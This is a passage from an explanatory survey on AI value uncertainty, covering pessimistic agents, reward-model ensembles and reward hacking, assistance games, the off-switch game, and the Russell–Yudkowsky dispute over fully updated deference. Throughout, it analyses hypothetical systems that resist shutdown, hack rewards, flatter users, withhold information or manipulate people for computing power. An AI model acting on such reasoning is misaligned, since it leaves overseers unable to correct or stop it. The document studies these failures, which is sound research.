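Yudkowsky makes a more general argument. Caution leads a system to avoid options for which its current estimate, U, may be far from the formal target, T, but people need it to avoid options for which U is far from the intended values, V. The protection therefore depends on how well the system's doubt about T indicates the real gap between U and V. If it is a poor indicator for some options, a search over enough options is likely to find them.

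Uncertainty can fail as a guide even if the system is exactly as uncertain about T as it should be. After ten years of receipts, the shopping service would be rightly confident about T, so caution would not stop it from ordering sweets that the family regrets buying.

Doubt about T also fades as the system learns. In Yudkowsky's example, programmers define human values in terms of human brains, but the definition is flawed and actually favours giving people heroin. At first the system knows little about brains, so it is unsure what the definition implies and avoids drastic actions. Later it scans a brain in complete detail, resolves its doubt and starts giving people heroin.

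Yudkowsky points out a problem with deliberately keeping the system uncertain by choosing a target that even a very capable system could never become certain about. If the system can't get strong evidence about its target, it won't treat people shouting "stop" as strong evidence either.

Designers could instead have the system consider a very wide range of value functions, in the hope that one is close to V, and avoid anything that scores badly on any of them. Such a system might never act, since almost any action would score badly on at least one function in a wide enough range. Yudkowsky expects that programmers would become impatient and switch off the caution in cases that seemed safe. The search would then favour cases they had wrongly judged safe.

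### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) works out mathematically what permanent caution could achieve and what its drawbacks would be. The paper defines an agent that is uncertain which world-model is true, where a world-model predicts the observations and rewards that follow from the agent's actions. At each step, the agent does the following:

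1. It ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a fixed share of its belief, β, such as 95 per cent.
2. It works out how much reward each possible policy would earn under the least favourable of these models, and prefers the policy for which this worst case is best.
3. It lets a mentor choose the action if even the best worst case is zero, or if it estimates that the mentor might earn much more. The mentor can be a person or a policy that designers already trust.

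Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened in the agent's history. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true world-model. The number c compares this with the probability it gives to a variant in which everything is the same until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. If c × w is 0.001, for example, a 99 per cent guarantee requires a β of 0.99999.

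The proof depends on this variant. Until E happens, the variant predicts everything exactly as well as the true model, so no evidence can lower its probability relative to the true model's. If β is high enough to keep the variant in the set, any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent then picks another plan or asks the mentor.

This is a strong answer to the worry that doubt fades, because the agent stays uncertain about an untried event until somebody tries it, however much else the agent learns. The designers also don't have to describe the event or be able to recognize it. In the heroin story, they would not have needed to think of altered brains, as long as the mentor would never have altered any.

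Cohen and Hutter also prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as its mentor, and that the probability of it asking for help falls to zero. It can do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, heads earns 1 point and tails half a point, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. They argue, less formally, that people often miss patterns in their surroundings that are 99 per cent likely to be real, and that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent would exploit these.

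Pessimism might also help when the agent is unsure what its reward stands for. Suppose operators type the agent's rewards on a keyboard. Under one model, the reward is whatever number someone types, so seizing the keyboard would earn a very high reward. Under another, the reward is the operators' satisfaction, so seizing the keyboard would earn little. An agent that considers both models and assumes the worst would leave the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter present this only as an informal argument, and they advise taking the danger more seriously than the reassurance.

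The main drawback is that the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented catastrophe would also avoid an unprecedented cure, unless the mentor acted first. Designers who wanted the cure could lower β, but that would also weaken the protection against catastrophes, which is close to the shortcut Yudkowsky expected.

The theorem also requires the true world to be among the agent's models, and it covers only catastrophes the mentor would not cause. Nobody could run the agent except with very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter offer it as an ideal that practical methods might approximate.

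### Several reward models at once

An ordinary reward model gives each output a single score, with no indication of how reliable that score is. Researchers have tried to measure reliability by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and treating disagreement among their scores as a sign of uncertainty.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimization. Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with five proxy reward models instead of one. They trained all five on the same comparisons and varied only the random starting values and the order of the data. A larger gold model again stood in for people. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels, because human raters disagree at least that often.

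They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 outputs, all three raised the final gold score, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The gold score did not decline under the two cautious rules, the lowest score and the variance penalty. It still declined under the plain average when the labels were noisy, so caution helped beyond what the extra models contributed.

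The decline was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty (weight 0.01) for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2, which made the final result noticeably worse.

A test with real human comparisons was less encouraging. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles of reward models that shared the same pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from general text) with ensembles of models pretrained separately. A larger reward model judged best-of-n summaries against the original model's. The best-of-n summaries won 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 90 per cent with one that did not. More varied ensembles helped more,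 but the gains were modest.

Even the varied ensembles shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the proportion of its answers written as lists rose to about 50 per cent, although lists made up only about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training comparisons. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

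These models give different scores in borderline cases, where small differences in training change the score. Far from the training data, they can all extrapolate wrongly in the same way, for example by overrating length. The variance between their scores is then small, so the penalty has almost no effect, just as the Bayesian correction does little when the noise is assumed to be 10 but is actually 100.

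### Newer penalties for uncertain rewards

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula covers all three ways of combining an ensemble. They imagine an adversary who can make low rewards more probable than the ensemble suggests, but who pays for each departure from it. The reward that remains is

−λ log(average of e<sup>−r/λ</sup>)

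where r ranges over the ensemble's scores and λ sets the adversary's price. Hahami and colleagues let λ also be the strength of the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 2 points and the other two give it −2. The average is 1.2. With λ at 10, the formula gives about 1.1, with λ at 1 about −0.5, and with λ at 0.1 about −1.8, which is close to the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it reduces to the average minus the variance divided by 2λ.

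A derivation that assumes no adversary gives the same expression with the signs reversed, so uncertainty raises the reward. Caution therefore doesn't follow from the mathematics of uncertainty alone. Hahami and colleagues add that a penalty helps only if the variance reflects the reward model's actual uncertainty, and that a variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71 per cent.

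Other researchers try to estimate uncertainty better with a single reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the harm an unreliable score can do. A user asks for a brief, practical tip, and the language model writes four answers. The reward model gives 8 points to a good, short answer and 20 to a long one full of buzzwords. The four scores average 9, so training slightly discourages the good answer (−0.15 on a standardized scale) and strongly encourages the bad one (+1.66).

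Pan and colleagues use a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, and training gives less weight to answers with a wide range. They adjust the ranges on held-out examples until the ranges contain the true score as often as they should. They report that this reduced reward hacking in experiments on three sets of preference data. But the guarantee that the ranges will be as reliable on new answers assumes that those answers resemble the held-out ones, and optimization tends to make them differ.

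Even perfectly calibrated uncertainty ranges would probably not have stopped GPT-4o from flattering its users, because a reward model can correctly predict, with little uncertainty, that people will approve of a flattering answer.

Some recent methods measure how unfamiliar an answer is. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes rewards that depend on features that varied little in the language model's outputs before reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines the reward model's uncertainty with disagreement among human raters, and reports 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking in simulated grid worlds, which are far simpler than anything a language model deals with.

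Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, give clearer evidence from a language model. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. If the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unfamiliar, so they subtract a penalty from its reward. They trained the network only on answers to school-level maths problems, then used it to help choose the best of 512 answers to each question in three sets. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct.

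| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-level maths (GSM8K) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three question sets, including on questions unlike those used to train it. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. Much of the benefit therefore came from staying close to ordinary answers, as Cohen and Hutter's conservative agent does. Staying close is sensible when ordinary answers are often correct, but it gives up most of what people hoped to gain from the search.

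Yu and colleagues also tried larger networks, which predicted the reward model's representations more accurately but were slightly worse at preventing reward hacking. They could predict the representations of unfamiliar answers too, so the prediction error no longer helped much to identify those answers.

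## Does deferring to people, as in assistance games, close the loopholes?

A system that is unsure what people value can ask them instead of avoiding every doubtful option. Deference means leaving a decision to people because their choice is evidence of what is valuable. It removes the incentive to win approval by misleading people, and it can stop a bad plan if the system doubts the plan and people can see that it is bad. But a confident system has little reason to ask, even when its confidence is misplaced, and people may answer wrongly or lack the facts they need.

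### Why fooling the person doesn't pay

In an assistance game, the person and the machine share a reward, R(s, a<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>M</sub>; θ), where s is the state of the world, a<sub>H</sub> and a<sub>M</sub> are their actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ at the start, so the machine gains by learning about it and she gains by teaching the machine.

RLHF scores a system by people's feedback, so an output that fools a rater counts as a success. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, point out that an assistance game removes the incentive to fool people, because the machine's score depends on the person's actual reward. If the person wrongly believes that a faulty program works, the score is still low.

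In an example from *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024), an assistant tries to install CUDA, software that lets programs use graphics processors, on a remote computer that keeps no log. The installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she can run the experiment only when the installation worked, which raises her average to 0.5. The best assistant in this example therefore reveals its own failures, whereas earlier work had found that RLHF can reward a system for hiding error messages.

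However, a real machine has to estimate θ from what people do, so the gap between T and V remains. The shopping service could be built to maximize the family's actual reward and still order sweets.

### Act, ask or switch off

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study deference in a very small assistance game. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person, but it is unsure what U is. It has three options:

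- **Act:** it carries out the action without giving her a chance to stop it, for example by disabling its off switch. The result is worth U.
- **Ask:** it proposes the action and waits. She either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
- **Switch off:** it shuts itself down, which is worth 0.

If the person allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, asking is never worse than the better of the other two options. The robot's expected gain from asking is

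min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

where E is an average over the robot's beliefs. When the action looks good on balance, the smaller term is the one on the right, which is the harm that the person's veto would prevent, weighted by its probability. The gain is above zero whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1. If the standard deviation is 2, the robot assigns a 31 per cent probability to the action being harmful, and asking is worth about 0.40 more than acting. If the standard deviation is 0.5, that probability falls to 2 per cent, and asking is worth only about 0.004 more.

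The robot therefore defers less as it becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified. If the action's true value were −20, asking would save the person 20, but the more confident robot would still expect asking to gain only 0.004. In the game, asking has no drawbacks. If it wasted even 0.01 worth of the person's time, this robot would act without asking. After ten years of receipts, the shopping service would likewise be too confident about the sweets to ask the family, although a single question might have revealed its mistake.

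The robot in this game waits because the person's decision depends on U and so provides information about U, not because the robot follows a rule of obedience. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would have no advantage over the better of acting and shutting down.

### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability

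1 / (1 + e<sup>−U/β</sup>)

where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 1, she wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 27 per cent of the time, and she lets an action worth −1 go ahead equally often. When the robot's belief is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from asking becomes

σ² × (average slope of her probability of allowing the action, as U rises) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot)

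The gain from asking increases with the robot's uncertainty and her sensitivity to U. The last term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. With β = 1, the uncertain robot in the earlier example still gains about 0.21 by asking. The confident robot would lose about 0.23 by asking, so it would act without her approval.

This is sometimes the right decision. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot could apply the same reasoning to an adult whose judgement it underrates.

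Designers can't solve this by making the robot much less certain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to ask but less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, and a capable planner has very many.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, compares a robot that obeys every order with one that infers what the person wants and disobeys orders that seem mistaken. The second robot can always do better if it has a perfect model of what the person might want. But if its model leaves out something she cares about, it disobeys more than it should. For example, if the designers forget to include privacy, the robot may treat her orders to protect her privacy as mistakes.

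Milli and colleagues found that irrelevant extra features have the opposite effect, making the robot more obedient, though it still achieves more than it would by obeying blindly. They therefore recommend erring towards a model that is too complex. They also propose a warning sign. A robot that adopts whichever values best explain its orders should nearly always obey the first one, so if it would disobey, its model is probably missing something and it should become more obedient. This is one of the few remedies in the field that may detect an omission nobody has suspected, but it can work only if the missing feature affects an order that people give.

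*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the step in which the machine learns from data. A person first sends it comparisons, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. The machine infers her tastes and then decides whether to use a new recipe, keep the old one or leave the choice to her. The analysis confirms that a machine needs uncertainty to defer to someone who sometimes chooses wrongly, though uncertainty may not be enough. In 1,000 simulated games, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a machine that kept only its best single estimate of her tastes never deferred. A system that relied on an ordinary reward model's single score would also lack uncertainty as a reason to defer.

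Both players in this analysis know the correct prior distribution of the person's tastes, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) notes that a machine in an assistance game may ignore instructions if its prior is inaccurate. This is a serious weakness, because people most need to correct a system when its beliefs are wrong.

Carey and Everitt propose three separate conditions for keeping control of a system. The system must shut down whenever the person tells it to. It must make sure she gives that instruction whenever stopping it would be better for her than letting it continue. Shutting it down must also leave her no worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline. Without this last condition, a system could make itself so indispensable that she would never have reason to stop it.

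They prove that a system meeting all three conditions does not harm the person on average. But the system has to keep her informed enough to judge its future behaviour, and the guarantee still allows some manipulation if other benefits outweigh it. For example, the system might cure cancer while manipulating her into giving it more computing power.

### A correction that doesn't get through

People may also be unable to correct a system because of how it interprets their actions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show this with a person and a robot building a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each partner will add one more. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

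Suppose the person wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 0.2. She puts her block at the side. The robot assumes that she chooses as if she were building alone, so she would certainly do this if she wanted A and would do it half the time if she wanted B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A rises to

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot still considers B more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes B, the wrong shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have added one at the side and completed B anyway. Whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third, she can't get A whatever she does, even if the robot considers her perfectly rational.

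The robot does better if it assumes that she takes its reaction into account. If she wanted B, she would put her block on top, because that rules out A. The robot can therefore infer from a block at the side that she wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning produces the best possible joint strategy in games where each goal has its own signal and giving the signal doesn't reduce the person's reward.

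The proof applies in the limit of perfectly rational players. Someone who wanted B and casually put her block at the side would now get A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this kind of worry by arguing that the robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result. That improves on a robot that nobody can redirect, but people benefit only if they understand how the robot will interpret their actions.

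### A building assistant in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for very simple tasks, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person sees a plan of a house, but the assistant does not. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

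Assistants trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method barely helped. They made many mistakes because they didn't know the goal, so they learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues' method, trains a neural network to predict the goal and the person's next actions, and searches through possible futures as game-playing programs do. With a simulated person, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

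To help the standard method, Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. This small departure from the shared reward created a new loophole. They warn that it could be dangerous, because an assistant might gain by preventing the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

The method also requires a simulated person to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Those that only maximized the reward predicted people's actions badly and built far too fast. One completed 99 per cent of the house in ten minutes, while real people completed 80 per cent. Those that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly, completing about 40 per cent. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and completed about 75 per cent.

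Using that simulated person, they compared three ways of training an assistant.

| Training method | Share of house built by the assistant | Person's building actions |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 245 |
| Predicting what the person would do next | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also imitating an expert human assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| Assistance game | 26.0% | 179 |

Real people also worked with the assistant and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. The assistant saved them a significant number of actions. Participants were impressed that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the rest itself.

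This is good evidence that machines can learn to defer to corrections in a fairly complex task, but weaker evidence about loopholes. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their method with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to single moves such as a step to the left, so they didn't test whether an assistance game reduces deception. They also knew the exact goal of every training game and could score the assistant by it, which nobody can do for human values.

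For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using written task descriptions as the goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, but it would gain by fooling the judge. The judge would be a learned value model, so its errors would be the new loopholes.

### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

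In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

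| Person's computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which earns an average reward of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. Acting alone then leads at worst to a harmless failure worth −1, and when the assistant does ask, she can infer that the code is for version 2.0. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational person, even though it shares her reward.

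Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal if the assistant's observations add nothing to what the person knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving her more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant of the example with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always asks if she knows only the first digit of her version number. If she knows the whole number, it runs one kind of code without asking, and the average value rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send her more messages can also make it ask less often, unless it can tell her everything it knows.

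In all these examples the assistant knows the correct value of each outcome, so bypassing the person helps her. If it had the values wrong, the same policy would remove her chance to object. Designers therefore can't count on the off-switch argument for systems that know much more than their supervisors, and those systems' mistakes would be the hardest for people to notice in any other way.

An assistant may also have reason to limit what people see. Emmons and colleagues describe a person who asks for a list of available CUDA versions without knowing which will work with her other software. The assistant knows but has no way to tell her, so its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. If she knows it does this, the shorter list is more informative than the full one.

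Another of their examples is closer to deception. An assistant is trying to learn which of two kinds of computer a person prefers, but the two computers available are the same kind. It makes one look like the other kind and watches which she picks, so that it can make better choices for her later.

Emmons and colleagues prove that neither kind of interference is necessary if the person and the machine can freely tell each other everything they know. They doubt that communication is enough in practice, because it takes time, and people and machines will sometimes misunderstand each other.

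People's mistakes create a further incentive to withhold information, even when neither side has private information. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better. If she makes mistakes at the rate used above (β = 1) and has only the summary, she compares an expected value of 4 with 0, chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the full manual, she often chooses wrongly when the better setting is worth only 1, and her average falls to 3.86. The best assistant therefore gives her only the summary.

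Most people would welcome a good summary. But the assistant decides whether to withhold the manual based on its model of her mistakes. If it underrated her judgement, it would withhold information she could have used, and she might have no way of discovering that it had underrated her.

### Which harmful plans would still get through?

In the heroin story, a system playing an assistance game would have proposed its plan to the programmers first if it had enough doubt about what they wanted, and they would have refused. It would also have asked about cocaine and the undiscovered drug, so nobody would have needed to ban either in advance, which is a substantial advantage over a list of prohibitions.

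The plan to alter human brains is a harder case because the programmers would reject it if they understood it, but they might miss the harm in a long technical proposal even if the system hid nothing. A veto removes only the plans that people recognize as bad, so the harmful plans that remain are the ones that both the system and the people misjudge.

Asking also fails if people's answers misrepresent what they want. The users who gave GPT-4o's flattering responses a thumbs-up would probably have approved them in advance too. A system could allow for this if it had an accurate model of people's mistakes, but it can't learn one from behaviour alone, as Marta's cake showed. The system also has less to learn after each answer, so it has less reason to ask and may eventually have none, a problem known as fully updated deference.

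## What happens to deference once the system has learned all it can?

Once a system expects to learn nothing more from people, it acts on its own conclusions about what they value, even if those conclusions are wrong and people are trying to stop it. This is the problem of fully updated deference, which Yudkowsky's organization, MIRI, raised as an objection to relying on uncertainty to keep systems open to correction. Deference therefore can't make up for a false formal target, though it may still protect people while the system has much to learn.

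### Three plans for a piece of land

Suppose a town asks an AI system to develop some empty land. The system thinks the residents want a wood, a football ground or allotments, each equally likely. The one they want is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. If the system let itself be switched off, the residents would develop the land themselves, less skilfully, and the result would be worth 0.6. The last column of the table shows what happens if they want the land to stay a meadow, an option the system has never considered.

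| What the system does | Value the system expects | Value if residents want a meadow |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses and builds one of the three | 1/3 | 0 |
| Gives each a third of the land | 1/3 | 0 |
| Lets itself be switched off | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Finds out which of the three is right, then builds it | Nearly 1 | 0 |

Switching off is much better than guessing, and the advantage grows with the number of possibilities. With 1,000 equally likely plans, a guess is worth only 0.001, so the residents could be very poor developers and still do better. Switching off is also better after a mistake. If the system starts planting trees and the residents try to switch it off, it can rule out the wood, but a guess between the other two plans is worth 0.5, which is still less than the 0.6 from switching off.

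However, the system expects to do even better by staying on and finding out which plan is right. If doing so lowers the payoff by 0.02, it expects 0.98. The residents' rush to the switch is useful evidence, but the system can learn from it without letting them reach the switch.

More evidence doesn't help if the residents want a meadow, because the system gave that a probability of zero. It has to interpret each objection to building as evidence of what the residents would prefer it to build. It might choose allotments because people complained about them least.

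*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute, gives a more extreme example, a system whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The system is unsure only about the colour, so it has a good reason to ask people, but once they answer "red", it has no further use for them.

Such doubt can run out quickly. Three equally likely possibilities contain about 1.6 bits of uncertainty, which two yes-or-no questions can remove. In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, michaelcohen uses the average KL divergence between a system's later beliefs and its present ones to measure how much it still expects to learn. This quantity eventually falls to zero, and he believes its sum over all time is finite. A system learning human values would start with far more doubt than the one developing the land, but that doubt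 would also be limited.

### Why deference can fail before the learning is finished

The system in the example would resist the off switch from the first day, when it still knew nothing about which plan was right. Let q be the probability it assigns to eventually finding the right plan. Staying on is worth about q, so the system accepts being switched off only if q is below 0.6. A more capable learner has a higher q, so deference weakens as systems improve.

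Yudkowsky argues that if a system can predict what it will want to do after seeing all the evidence, it has a reason to protect its ability to do that. It may still ask people many questions and pay close attention to the answers, but obeying an instruction to shut down would prevent it from using what it learns.

Designers could try to keep q low by making the system doubt that it will ever identify its target. Yudkowsky's objection to permanent doubt applies here too, since a system that can learn nothing from the residents' choices has no reason to leave the land to them. And if the residents would make good use of the land, a capable system could learn what they want by watching them and then use the land better than they would.

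For this approach to work, the system would have to believe that its reasoning will reach the wrong answer even after it has allowed for that possibility. Yudkowsky compares this to a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that whichever you choose will be wrong. Yudkowsky suggests the puzzle as a direction for research but doesn't claim to know how to build such a belief into a system.

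A repeated game shows how the prospect of learning more can lead a system to ignore a shutdown order. In the original off-switch game, the system makes one proposal and the game ends, so it loses no later opportunities by shutting down. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the game to 100 rounds and gives the system two actions. Suppose the first is worth −1 each time and the second is worth 2. The system proposes the first, and the person tells it to shut down. It correctly infers that the first action is bad, but it stays on to propose the second, which could earn 198 over the remaining 99 rounds.

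The essay repairs this by giving the person a second possible reply, "wait". She can then reserve "shut down" for cases where no available action is worth taking, and the system gains nothing by staying on after she says it. The essay adds that even the disobedient systems in its examples usually pause or gather information instead of carrying out the rejected plan. But the repair works only if the system correctly models how she chooses between the two replies. One reader comments that a person's irrationality would do little damage if the system had an exact model of it. The serious problems arise when the system's model of her is wrong, or when the range of values it considers possible is wrong.

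### A sign error that no order can correct

Deference can also fail in a very simple system that has not tried to protect itself. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) demonstrates this with a programming error. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the original name for assistance games.

A machine chooses between a safe route, which is always worth 1, and a risky one, which is worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky route is worth either 2 or −50. A person who knows θ recommends a route, and the machine, which doesn't know θ, treats her recommendation as evidence about it.

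With probability 0.9, the programmers have written the reward correctly. With probability 0.1, they have typed a plus instead of a minus, and the machine values the risky route at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky route whatever she recommends, even if it learns the value of θ perfectly.

In 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1. The person loses 50 in each of these cases, which lowers her average by 2.5. The other cases can add at most 1.45, so she loses at least 1.05 on average, whatever she does.

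Carey then adds an off switch partway along the risky route. If the machine decides for itself whether to obey, the switch makes no difference in the worst cases, because the faulty machine expects 54 from carrying on. If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to shut down whenever the human tells it to, she can always recommend the safe route and order a shutdown if the machine takes the other one. A correct machine then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

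This doesn't contradict the theorem that an uncertain machine gains by letting a rational person decide. The theorem assumes that the machine draws correct conclusions about the person's reward from what she does, and the sign error makes that assumption false. Carey notes that a mistaken prior could cause the same failure.

The hard-coded switch works only if the machine has to pass it. If there is a way around, the faulty machine takes it, and the game becomes a loss again. Carey considers two ways to remove the incentive to go around:

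- **A large reward for shutting down:** the faulty machine stops when told to, but a correct machine also heads for the switch, so nobody gets any useful work.
- **Compensation for shutting down:** the machine receives whatever it would have expected to earn by continuing. It then lets itself be stopped if avoiding the switch costs it even a little. But if avoiding the switch brings a small gain, perhaps because the machine can use the switch's parts for something else, it avoids the switch.

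A test of the machine's model may also fail to detect the error. Milli and colleagues proposed that a machine obey people for a while and keep deferring if it can't predict their orders. Carey imagines a machine that mistakenly treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same. It sees a person repeatedly order that action, predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test. It then performs the bad version every time, so if the good version was shutting down, she can never switch it off.

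Carey doesn't estimate how often such errors would occur, and the chances and losses in the game are invented. But the example shows that a system can value human instructions in general and still have no reason to follow a crucial one.

### Russell and Yudkowsky

Stuart Russell founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which developed assistance games as an approach to AI safety. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* contains his replies to MIRI's argument, along with Yudkowsky's answers.

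Russell objected that a sensibly designed system would never reach the disastrous state in the paperclip example. It would start with weak beliefs about a very broad range of possible values and narrow them gradually, asking permission and acting cautiously in the meantime. Its designers would have to rule out every other possibility at the start for it to become certain that people want coloured paperclips. In Russell's view, the example would then illustrate the familiar point that a system with a fixed goal resists being switched off.

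Yudkowsky answered that the system can stop deferring before it is certain. Once further evidence is no longer worth gathering, it maximizes the average of the values it still considers possible. He said that MIRI's concern applied to "any rule that we or anybody knows how to state". He thought each such rule would lead to an average so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about.

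Russell also argued that a small error would be tolerable. Even if the system could never learn the true values, a substitute that gave people at least 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had would probably still leave them far better off than their own efforts would.

This is right on Russell's definition, which measures the error by the value people lose. But a target could also be 0.1 per cent wrong by leaving out one item in a thousand, and if that item is freedom, the loss could be enormous. Russell needs some reason to expect the error to be small in his sense, and the heavy-tailed errors and omitted values described earlier are reasons to doubt that it will be. Yudkowsky states his prediction about every known rule with great confidence but doesn't prove it.

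Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed less about whether learning values is progress. Russell compared it to calculating the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down a correct algorithm is an advance on guessing the answer, even though someone still has to get the algorithm right. Yudkowsky agreed, but he thought people would never need to stop a system with a perfect rule for learning values and would be unable to stop one with a flawed rule.

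Russell's last reply returned to MIRI's off-switch example, in which the system keeps observing people when they want to turn it off. He asked what harm this could do if observing were guaranteed to be safe. If it were not, he argued, perhaps because the system was using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the system would be unsure whether people wanted it to continue and would have a reason to ask. This is a good answer for a system that understands what people might object to, but one that assigns no probability to the relevant objection may wrongly believe that observing is harmless.

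One participant in a related discussion argues that a good reasoner would notice such a gap. If people insist on shutting down a system that had put the chance of their wanting to at one in a billion, it should suspect that its list of possible values is incomplete and add new ones. Scientists do something similar when an experiment gives a result that none of their theories allows. However, designers would have to build in this step, because ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't add hypotheses. The evidence would also have to look surprising, and in the meadow example, complaints about football grounds and allotments might look like normal disagreement about which to build.

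### When refusing to shut down would help people

Ivan Vendrov defends value uncertainty by separating two questions that he thinks MIRI's example combines: whether the system gives any probability to people's true values, and whether a system that does would be wrong to refuse a shutdown.

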